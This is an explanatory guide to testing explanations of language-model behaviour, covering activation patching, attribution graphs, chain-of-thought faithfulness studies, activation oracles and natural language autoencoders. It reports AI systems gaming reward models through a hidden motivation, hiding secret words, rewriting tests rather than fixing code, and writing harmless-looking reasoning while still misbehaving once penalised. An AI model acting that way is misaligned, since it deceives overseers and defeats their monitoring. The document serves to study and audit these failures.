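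In its written explanation, the agent goes further still and describes the names as creating "a semantic prior that overrides my own mathematical reasoning". It writes in the first person because the researchers use these reports to train models to explain themselves. The experiments changed only the prompt, so they support a claim about names in the prompt. The idea that a "prior" exists and "overrides" something is a guess about the inside of the model, and perhaps about its training. Gemma may well have learned from a lot of code in which `max` and `min` are limits, but these experiments didn't test that. Karvonen and colleagues define their explanations as claims about behaviour. They treat the measured rates as ground truth but not the agent's prose, which they expect to be partly wrong in many cases.

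### Changing what happens inside

A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or piece of a word. Later layers build on the activations of earlier ones. Researchers with access to the model can change these activations directly.

One way to do this is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some activations in one run with saved activations from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with three runs:

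1. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
3. The model runs on the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one word position the researcher swaps in the activation from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the researcher may say that this activation was enough to produce the Paris answer in the Colosseum prompt. *PatchLens* reads an unchanged answer as a sign that the relevant information was somewhere else. The information could also have been in several places, so that changing one made no difference. Researchers repeat the experiment over many layers, word positions and pairs of prompts.

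Patching shows why the model gave one answer rather than another, and the choice of prompts determines which answers are compared. Here, the comparison is between "Paris" and "Rome". Whatever leads the model to name a city at all is probably much the same in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing and the experiment won't detect it.

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and check what the model can no longer do. If the model no longer gives the same answer, the component was necessary in that run, given that everything else was working. If the answer stays the same, the model could manage without the component but may still have been using it, as with the written reasoning in the planted-hint experiment.

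Both methods require the researcher to decide what to change. Attribution graphs help with that decision by proposing which components matter and how they connect. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them as follows:

1. A model's individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a substitute for part of the model, made of millions of "features" that more often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas.
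2. For a given prompt, they freeze the model's attention, which determines how much each word position draws on earlier ones. They also add a correction for whatever the substitute gets wrong, so that its output matches the original model's exactly.
3. The input to each feature is now a plain sum. The contribution of feature *s* to a later feature *t* is the activation of *s* multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. These contributions are the arrows of the graph.
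4. They delete the features and arrows that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of features about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph accounts for.
5. They group similar features by hand and label the groups.
6. They intervene on those features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin. To test the Texas step, the researchers first found California features using a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

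Before that experiment, the Texas step was a hypothesis about a substitute for the model. Afterwards, the researchers could say that the model itself uses something like a Texas step on this prompt, but not that this step is the only route to the answer.

### How often attribution graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is an informal estimate from March 2025, for a model that was small even at the time.

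Some of the failures have known causes. Because the method freezes attention, a graph shows what information moved between word positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text just after the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. On the planted-hint question, such a graph might likewise show that the model had picked out option B but not whether the professor's opinion was the reason.

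Graphs also show only active features. When Claude 3.5 Haiku makes up an answer, part of the cause can be that its "can't answer" features are inactive. A researcher won't see those features in the graph unless she already suspects they matter and adds them.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) examines the type of substitute that Ameisen and colleagues use. In a toy model whose workings are fully known, the substitute can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. It still reproduces the behaviour, but the graph then shows the wrong route. The direct arrow from Dallas to Austin might in principle be such an artefact, but an intervention on the original model supports the Texas step.

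Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a related method in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, using mistakes that small open models make on standard benchmarks. To explain why a model produced a particular wrong word rather than the right one, they needed a clear first wrong word and an alternative that would have put the model back on track. They found such a pair in 41% of the failures on mathematics problems but in only 17% on long agent tasks, which are closer to what overseers worry about. Even when they had a pair, the method was informative only in some cases.

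*Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, calls its graphs descriptive and says they do not show "causal mechanisms". An overseer should treat any attribution graph as descriptive until someone has tested it on the original model.

### How the experiments go wrong

An edit can change two things at once, even when it replaces only one word. An AI judge in Karvonen and colleagues' project flagged about one claim in ten for this reason. In one case, Gemma had to write a script introduction for the tabloid title "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". It invented a story about the actor's secret charity work, but not when the agent replaced "Crew" with "Fans". The researchers attribute this to a crew being a definite group of people who could receive gifts, whereas fans are a diffuse group. But the crew are also the actor's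 colleagues, so the swap alone can't show which difference mattered. Testing a title about his neighbours would help, because they are a definite group but not colleagues.

This kind of mistake tends to show up when two edits that should change the same factor give different results. Karvonen and colleagues looked for it by describing the purpose of each edit, such as removing a character from a story, and having another agent make the edit from scratch. About a tenth of the claims failed to reproduce.

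Backup pathways can hide a real cause. Suppose either of two pathways is enough to produce an answer. A researcher who ablates each one separately sees no change and might conclude that neither matters, though ablating both would remove the answer. This risk is probably common, since Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways at work in almost every prompt they examined. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore includes a check for redundant components in its audit steps for activation patching.

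The size of an arrow can also mislead, because a weak influence can decide the outcome if the alternatives are close. In the chocolate example, the graph also had a pathway through features that represent the biases the model had learned to indulge. It looked weak beside the pathways from general recipe features, but when the researchers pushed those bias features in the opposite direction, the answer changed from "Chocolate" to "vegetables".

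A third danger is that the experimenter puts the model into a state it would never reach by itself, so its output may reveal little about ordinary runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) offers tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input do this, which may make the resulting claims unreliable. It recommends replacing words with comparable ones, as in the swap of the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum.

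Lindsey and colleagues often suppress a feature by giving it a negative activation, which a feature never has in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues did this while Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59, which makes 95. Their experiments support a separate pathway for the last digit, because suppressing some features on that pathway weakened the others on it, while the features that estimate the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers the model gave. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, and by the same logic 6 plus 6 should have given 92.

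An experimenter can suspect that an intervention has put the model in an unnatural state if the output turns into nonsense rather than the expected alternative, or if the intervention has to be unusually strong to have any effect. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues needed stronger interventions to replace Texas with places that aren't American states, which suggests that the features for those places fitted less naturally into the model's computation.

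### Scores without arrows

Many explanation tools score each input by how much it contributed to the output. SHAP, one of the best known, compares a prediction with a baseline and divides the difference among the inputs. The methods that Tan and colleagues draw on also split one number into parts that add up to it. Such scores can accurately describe what a model used without showing which inputs caused others.

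Suppose the company in the recruitment example uses a formula that adds 3 points for each year of work and deducts 10 for a career break. The applicant scored 52, and would have scored 68 without her two-year career break. With 68 as the baseline, SHAP assigns −10 to the break and −6 to her two fewer years of work, which together account for the 16-point difference.

Those scores describe the formula correctly, but a recruiter who sees −10 beside "career break" may conclude that the applicant would have scored 62 without the break. The break also left her with two years' less experience, so its total effect was 16 points. The scores don't show that one item led to the other, and they would be the same if the causation had run the other way, for example if she had lost a job because of her short experience and that had led to the break. Some versions of SHAP take causal order into account,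 but someone has to supply that order first.

### What training did

Training is the hardest of the three to investigate, because the direct test is to train the model again with one thing changed. The developer of the recruitment tool could retrain the previous version without the past hiring decisions and see whether the low scores for career breaks return. Retraining a large model may cost far more than the $1.90 it costs to investigate a prompt.

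Comparing versions of the model saved at different points in training takes fewer resources and shows when the behaviour first appeared. This narrows the search but doesn't establish the cause, because many things change between one saved version and the next, and the suspected data may only have arrived at the same time as the real cause.

Developers who can't run the direct test may be tempted to settle for a plausible story, which is easy to produce. Karvonen and colleagues took four odd behaviours whose causes other researchers had already reported. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviours to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times per behaviour for its five best guesses at the cause. For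 every behaviour, the reported cause was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten. Such guesses can help developers list possible causes, but the models produced the other guesses just as easily, and a developer who has run no test can't tell which one to believe.

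## When the model explains itself

A developer can also ask a model to explain its own behaviour. The reply takes almost no effort to get and already reads like an explanation, so it is the easiest account to pass on to an overseer.

Some of these accounts come after the answer, when somebody asks the model how it got there. Such an account is more output from the same model. It cannot have caused the answer, and it can be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying, but its attribution graph showed separate pathways.

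In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) expect such errors because a model writes an explanation by the same process as any other text and has no information about how it computed the answer. They also warn that asking for an explanation may change the answer. The overseer could then be reading reasons for an answer the model would not otherwise have given.

### An early answer with two effects

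A chain of thought is harder to judge, because it comes before the answer and could have caused it. But when the reasoning is post hoc, the model's early answer causes both the reasoning and the final answer. For example, a model that has already reached "no" writes reasons for "no" and then answers "no". A reader who sees only the text can mistake the reasons for the cause of the answer, just as someone might think a falling barometer causes a storm.

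Lindsey and colleagues found a model doing something similar. They gave it a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which an intermediate value of 0.8 led to 4. According to Barez and colleagues, the attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hinted 4 to get the 0.8, so the written calculation reversed the actual order of cause and effect.

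*CASE* (2026) proposes a way to make the question affect the answer only through the model's reasoning. The method trains the model to depend more on its reasoning, and uses masking while the model runs to suppress the question's direct effect on the answer. Developers may therefore be able to change how much the answer depends on the reasoning, but an overseer can't assume they have.

Researchers had evidence of the problem by 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and their detailed explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

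The same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the model's reasoning to see whether its answer changed. They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. On algebra word problems, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school-level science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. Dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from extra computing time. Rewording made little difference, which suggests that the wording carried no hidden information. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning, perhaps because they needed it less.

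### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Those experiments changed text and watched the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the early answer inside the model. They used five small open models, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, that developers had trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions on four subjects:

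- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima
- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible
- whether a conclusion follows from a short logic puzzle

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers saved the model's activation at that final colon, before it had written any reasoning. They then built a probe, a simple formula that predicts something from an activation. From 500 training questions per subject, they averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" and subtracted the average of those that preceded a "no":

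*w* = average activation before "yes" − average activation before "no"

The result, *w*, is a direction that points from "no" towards "yes". For a new question with activation *x*, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between *x* and *w*:

*s* = (*x* · *w*) / (|*x*| |*w*|)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the "yes" average is (3, 1) and the "no" average is (1, 2), then *w* is (2, −1). A new activation of (4, 1) scores 0.76, and one of (1, 3) scores −0.14, so according to the probe, the first is more likely to precede a "yes".

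The researchers used the AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well the scores separate the two answers. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model went on to answer "yes" has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it went on to answer "no". With three questions of each kind, there are nine possible pairs, and if the "yes" question has the higher score in eight of them, the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

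For each model and subject, the researchers also took 50 correct answers and tampered with the reasoning. In one test they replaced it with an ellipsis. In another they had GPT-5 make small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Subject | AUC before any reasoning | Change in accuracy when the model reasons (points) | Answers changed by deleting the reasoning | Answers changed by substituting wrong reasoning |
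|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10 to +12 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1 to +3 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7 to +11 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to +24 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

On most tasks, the researchers could predict the model's final answer with an AUC above 0.9 before it wrote any reasoning. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and subject, deleting the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers.

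One of the two exceptions, the largest Gemma model on sports questions, looks odd. Deleting its reasoning changed 52% of its answers, about what random guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question. Yet it got 78% of the sports questions right when the researchers asked it to answer directly and gave it worked examples without reasoning. At that rate, it should have kept at least three-quarters of its correct answers. The ellipsis that replaced the reasoning may have disrupted its output. The result of a deletion test can therefore depend on how the tester deletes the reasoning.

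### Pushing the model towards the other answer

Accurately predicting a model's answer from its activations doesn't prove that the model has already chosen that answer. The activation for the iPhone sentence may represent a general concept such as "impossible", which would be enough to predict the answer. Cox and colleagues accept this and suggest that their probes detect concepts of this kind.

To test whether the direction affects what the model writes, they added a multiple of *w* to the model's activation at every word position while it wrote its reasoning and answer, replacing *x* with *x* + α*w*. A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to *w*.

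Pushing along *w* often flipped the model's answer, and in every case it did so more often than random pushes. The random pushes also flipped answers, at a rate that tended to level off near 50%, as it would if a strong enough push reduced the model to guessing. The contrast was clearest in the larger models, where random pushes mostly left the answer unchanged.

Under this steering, the models also gave different reasons. On a sports question, a steered model said that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. This is a confabulation, a fluent statement that its source does not support. In a random sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering, an AI judge classed 47 as using false premises that supported the answer and 40 as using true premises that did not support it. Another 108 had both faults, and the judge called the remaining 5 sound, presumably by mistake.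 When the judge classified the same 200 again, it gave about four in five the same label. Answers with false premises that supported them, as in the Messi example, were therefore well under half of the sample.

The false premises suggest that the early direction influences the reasoning. The cases with true premises and a wrong conclusion suggest that it can also influence the answer without going through the reasoning. This pattern fits a common cause of both the reasoning and the answer. But the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from directly biasing the choice of the last word. They say they can't yet tell these explanations apart, and that stopping the push before the answer would help.

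### Evidence that the reasoning matters

On the anachronism questions, the probes were almost perfect and deleting the reasoning changed little, so the models didn't need it. Yet wrong reasoning flipped more than half of the answers in all five models. Cox and colleagues conclude that a model can still abandon its early answer.

So the reasoning does influence the answer, even here. This influence is easy to miss because in an ordinary run the model writes reasoning that agrees with its early answer, so both favour the same final answer. An explainer would be wrong to say that the reasoning has no effect, and also wrong to say that the model answered "no" because of the reasoning if it would have answered "no" without it.

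On logical deduction, the probes predicted the answer less well, and reasoning improved the accuracy of four of the five models, by 24 points in one case. Those models were probably working out part of the answer as they wrote.

The researchers also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. The probes did markedly worse on every subject except anachronisms. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms, where the probes' AUC was above 0.9. The researchers speculate that the model depends more on the reasoning it writes. That would fit its training, but they tested only one reasoning model, and steering may have failed only because they pushed in the wrong place.

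A model's early preference for an answer can also be weak or strong. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters favoured each option before reasoning. They focused on Mistral-7B's answers to common-sense questions. When it started with a strong preference, it usually wrote shorter reasoning, spent more of it supporting its choice and less ruling out alternatives, and kept its initial answer. When its preference was weak, its answer depended more on the reasoning it wrote. The gains from reasoning differed accordingly, with Mistral's accuracy rising from 22% to 34% on algebra problems but falling from 71% to 69% on the common-sense questions.

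### Newer tests

Reasoning models still leave causes of their answers out of their written reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put the answer to a question in the prompt, and the models often adopted it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Given Zaman and Srivastava's objection to such tests, these figures don't show how often the written steps had no effect.

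Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, measure the effect of the text more directly, with three scores between −1 and 1. Each compares the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning with the probability after a change:

- Necessity: the researchers remove the reasoning. A score near 0 means the model would have given the same answer anyway.
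- Paraphrasability: they reword the reasoning. A clearly negative score means the exact wording matters, perhaps because it carries a hidden code.
- Substantivity: they swap in reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task. A score near 0 means the content doesn't matter, and that the model may be doing its real work internally while it writes filler.

The formula for necessity, with *p* for the original probability and *q* for the probability without the reasoning, is

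necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

To test the scores, the team trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to misbehave in a known way. One copy reasoned in code, one wrote about an unrelated problem, and one reasoned post hoc from an answer given in its prompt. Each score detected the fault it was designed to detect, though some of the signals faded or appeared late during training. The post hoc copy was a fairly easy case because the answer was in its prompt. A model that settles on an answer by itself may be harder to catch.

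The formula also makes small changes near certainty look large, because it uses logarithms. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability of the answer from 99% to 90%, necessity is 0.83. If it lowers the probability from 50% to 10%, necessity is only 0.54, though an overseer would surely think this change more important. Anyone who reports the score should therefore give the two probabilities as well.

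In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues published an intervention test that works inside the model, in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They had five open models answer questions directly and after reasoning. They used a tool that splits activations into features, much like the ones in attribution graphs, to find the features active at the answer in both runs. They then removed those shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, would be an effect of 0.6.

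Removing the shared features generally had a large effect, while removing the same number of other features had almost none. But the amount of overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. An example with above-average overlap had only about a 54% chance of an above-average effect. Some features with large effects never appeared in the written reasoning. So a reader who finds shared features between a model's reasoning and its answer has learned little about what caused the answer.

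The test doesn't show that the written reasoning was the cause, either. An early answer, or whatever produced it, could supply features to both runs. The researchers removed features from activations but did not change the text. They also studied only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, where it is least likely to have needed the reasoning. They and Lanham and colleagues were measuring different things, which may be why they found larger models more faithful when Lanham and colleagues had mostly found the opposite.

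Reading the reasoning closely is no substitute for such tests. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions with their answers and had it write the reasoning in between, as developers sometimes do to make training data. When they told it not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning. But the answer influenced the text more, as measured by how much seeing it reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word. Reasoning that looks open-ended can therefore be shaped from the start by an answer the model already has.

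### When written reasoning is a cause

A model's written reasoning is most likely to have caused its answer when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. This is often true of algebra problems and logic puzzles, where the model has to work out intermediate results and then use them. The reasoning is least likely to matter when the model could have answered at once, as with easy science questions or noticing that an iPhone doesn't belong in 1945. Liu and colleagues note that METR came to a similar view in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, as did a separate team testing models for scheming. Both thought that current models' reasoning may be a reliable record only on tasks the models can't do without it.

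The task's difficulty for the model matters, not its difficulty for the overseer. A calculation that a person finds hard may be trivial for a large model, and a problem that needed written steps last year may not need them now. Most of the experiments that looked inside models used open models of 20 billion parameters or fewer, so the point at which a task needs written steps could well be different in the systems that overseers meet at work. Even when a task is hard, the written reasoning may not matter. The trigonometry problem was too hard for the model, which used the hint to get around the difficulty.

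### Monitoring and summaries

Developers can use a chain of thought without treating it as a full explanation. OpenAI researchers have studied using a second model to read the reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of that work, reading the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions alone. But when the researchers penalised "bad thoughts" during training, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving.

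If a coding agent writes that it will rewrite the tests because it can't fix the program, an overseer has good reason to investigate, even if that sentence turns out not to have caused what the agent did. The absence of such statements from its reasoning is weak reassurance. It is weaker still if the developer has penalised them in training, so the overseer should ask the developer whether it has.

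Barez and colleagues also favour keeping chain of thought for monitoring and communication, as long as nobody treats it as a sufficient explanation without further checks. Many researchers seem to treat it as one. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, about 22% relied on it as an account of how the model worked, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts.

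Users of commercial chatbots often see only a model-written summary of the reasoning. This summary is an effect of the reasoning and plays no part in causing the answer. It can leave out a false start or the only mention of a hint, which makes it look more like a cause. Herrewijnen and colleagues also worry that models that turn technical explanations into plain prose may omit or invent causal claims, and they recommend tightly worded instructions, a fixed output format and a separate check.

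Even a perfect summary covers only what the model wrote. "Summary of the text the model wrote before answering" is an accurate label for it, but "How the model decided" implies a causal claim that may be untested. A user who has only the summary can't fully test that claim, because she can't delete or alter reasoning she never sees.

### Testing a stated reason before quoting it

Suppose the recruitment model writes its reasoning before it scores an application. For the applicant with the two-year career break, it writes that she "has never led a team", then scores her below the cut-off of 60. When the recruiter asks why, may the explainer quote the model's reason?

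That reason could be true in two ways. The sentence in the reasoning may have lowered the score, or her lack of leadership experience may have. The model could arrive at a low score because she hasn't led a team before it writes any reasoning, and then give that as its reason. Its reasoning would be post hoc, but its stated reason would still be correct, a possibility that Lanham and colleagues explicitly leave open. The recruiter mostly cares whether her lack of experience lowered the score, so the tester needs to change the application as well as the reasoning.

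1. **Delete the reasoning.** Zaman and Srivastava replace all of it with three dots and see whether the answer changes. The tester should also ask the model to answer directly, in case the dots confuse it.
2. **Alter the reasoning.** Change the stated reason to its opposite, keep the rest as it was, and take out any sentence that gives away the score.
3. **Alter the stated fact in the input.** *Position* (2026) describes this test: change the factors that the reasoning called decisive and check whether the model then behaves as its reasoning implies.
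4. **Remove the suspected real cause** from the input, and let the model write new reasoning.
5. **Compare the changes** with each other and with the effect of a harmless edit.

The test includes a harmless edit because models can react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. Herrewijnen and colleagues want testers to measure this sensitivity separately and to use repeated runs. The figures below are invented examples of what the tester might find.

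| What the tester changes | Runs that score below 60, out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| Rewords an unrelated line of the application | 88 |
| Deletes the reasoning | 86 |
| Alters the reasoning to say that she has led a team | 70 |
| Adds a team she led to the application | 85 |
| Fills the career break with ordinary work | 12 |

With 100 runs each, a difference of less than about 10 points from the top row could be chance. Altering the reasoning had a real effect, so what the model writes does have some influence on its decision. But deleting the reasoning made no clear difference, and neither did giving her the leadership experience that she supposedly lacked. Only filling the career break brought her above the cut-off in most runs. That edit also gave her two more years of work, so a further test would have to separate the effect of the break from the effect of the extra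 experience.

The explainer should therefore not tell the recruiter that the applicant scored low because she has never led a team. The explainer can write, "The model's generated explanation was that the applicant had never led a team, but adding that experience made little difference to her score. Her score depended mainly on her career break."

If adding leadership experience had raised the score in most runs, the explainer could name the lack of it as a cause, even if deleting the reasoning changed nothing. If deleting or altering the reasoning had changed the score and adding the experience had not, she could say that the written reasoning contributed, but not that the lack of experience did, because the score might have depended on a sentence the model would have written about almost anyone.

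If none of the changes had affected the model's behaviour, the cause would still be unknown. Several causes might each be enough to produce the behaviour alone, so the tester could check for this by removing suspected causes together. Until the tester finds a cause, the explainer can quote the model's stated reason only as something the model wrote.

A customer who sees only a summary can still reword the application, change the stated fact and remove the suspected cause. For a question like the recruiter's, those are the most useful tests anyway. She can use them to learn whether a fact in the application mattered, but not whether the model's reasoning did.

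## Tools that put a model's internal states into words

A developer who distrusts a model's account of itself can examine the model's activations instead, but overseers can't read these directly. Two recent kinds of tool turn them into English. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, and a natural language autoencoder describes them without needing a question. Both are language models, so they can also confabulate.

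### Questioning an activation oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it would inspect. To use one, a researcher runs the original model on some text and saves its activations at one layer. She then gives the oracle a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark holds the place of one saved activation. At each placeholder, the software takes the oracle's own activation *h* and adds the saved activation *v*, rescaled to the same length:

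*h* becomes *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

The oracle then answers in ordinary text, without ever seeing what the original model read.

The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about instructions the original model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the saved activations. In one test, the researchers used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internal states.

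An oracle that is right a fifth of the time may still be useful if an auditor can tell which of its answers are right. But Karvonen, Chua and colleagues warn that theirs often answers even when its confidence is low, because they didn't train it to express doubt.

Confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared several measures of confidence on four oracles, using the secret-word game with 20 possible words. The AUC in the table shows how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

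| How the tester measures confidence | Right answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 | 22% to 43% | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| Asks the same question 20 times and counts how often the commonest answer comes up | 22% to 43% | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Has the oracle score each of the 20 possible words | 53% to 65% | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The confidence an oracle states is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Another, reading a model that was hiding the word "blue", stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, while asking it repeatedly gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

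Scoring the possible words works best, but an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no list of candidates. She can still ask the oracle repeatedly and check the answers that recur, though it may well repeat a mistake. These results cover only one-word answers that a researcher can mark right or wrong, so they don't show how far to trust an oracle's answer about why a model did something.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles trained on the model being audited did worse than an oracle trained on the original version of that model. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to each hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of those copies. The effect was clearest with copies that gave hints and had been trained only on the word-hiding game. For these copies, an oracle trained on the original model named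 the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy that hid a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy that hid the same word.

A probe could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them without appearing in their answers. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read. An auditor should therefore not take an oracle's failure to mention something as evidence that it isn't there. It also seems safer to use an oracle trained on the model as it was before the suspect training.

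### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

An oracle can make up a plausible answer from the question alone, for example when someone asks whether the model represented the user as Russian. Partly for this reason, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, prefer a tool that needs no question. The tool also needs no examples of activations whose contents are already known, because the researchers judge a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it.

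The tool uses two modified copies of the model under study, called the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The original model doesn't change. One round of training goes like this:

1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers save its activation *h* at one word position, scaled to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with *h* inserted in place of one word, and writes a description *z*.
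3. The reconstructor reads only *z* and produces its own list of numbers, AR(*z*), as a guess at *h*.
4. The verbalizer earns a reward, which is higher the closer the guess is to *h*: *r*(*h*, *z*) = −|*h* − AR(*z*)|²
5. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that earn high rewards. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours the better ones. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to bring its guesses closer to the real activations.

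Suppose an activation has two numbers, (1, 0). If the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.6) from one description, the reward is −(0.2² + 0.6²) = −0.4. If it outputs (0.6, 0.8) from another, the reward is −0.8, so training favours descriptions like the first.

This reward doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers therefore start by training both on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. During later training, they penalise the verbalizer for drifting from this starting point. Some early runs without the summaries degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The finished tool's neat, topic-by-topic style comes from Claude's summaries, so it isn't evidence that the model's internal state was equally orderly.

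After the summaries, the reconstructions typically accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation among activations, and by the end of training they accounted for 60% to 80%.

### What Anthropic found with the tool

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had the same habit of recommending chocolate as the version that suggested it for soup. The habit was one of dozens that served a hidden motivation to do whatever the model had learned would be rated highly by the scoring system used in training. An AI auditing agent had to find that motivation without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

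That is a real gain, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the researchers had trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had found signs of the motivation. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motivation behind them. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Anthropic also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test, even when it wrote nothing about being tested. These signs appeared on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

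These percentages depend on a counting rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random word positions in each response and counted the response if at least one of the 50 indicated a test. If such descriptions occurred independently, a rate of about 0.6% per description would produce 26%. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only for comparisons. The comparison with real conversations does suggest that the tool detects something. So does another experiment, in which the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic and the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven sets.

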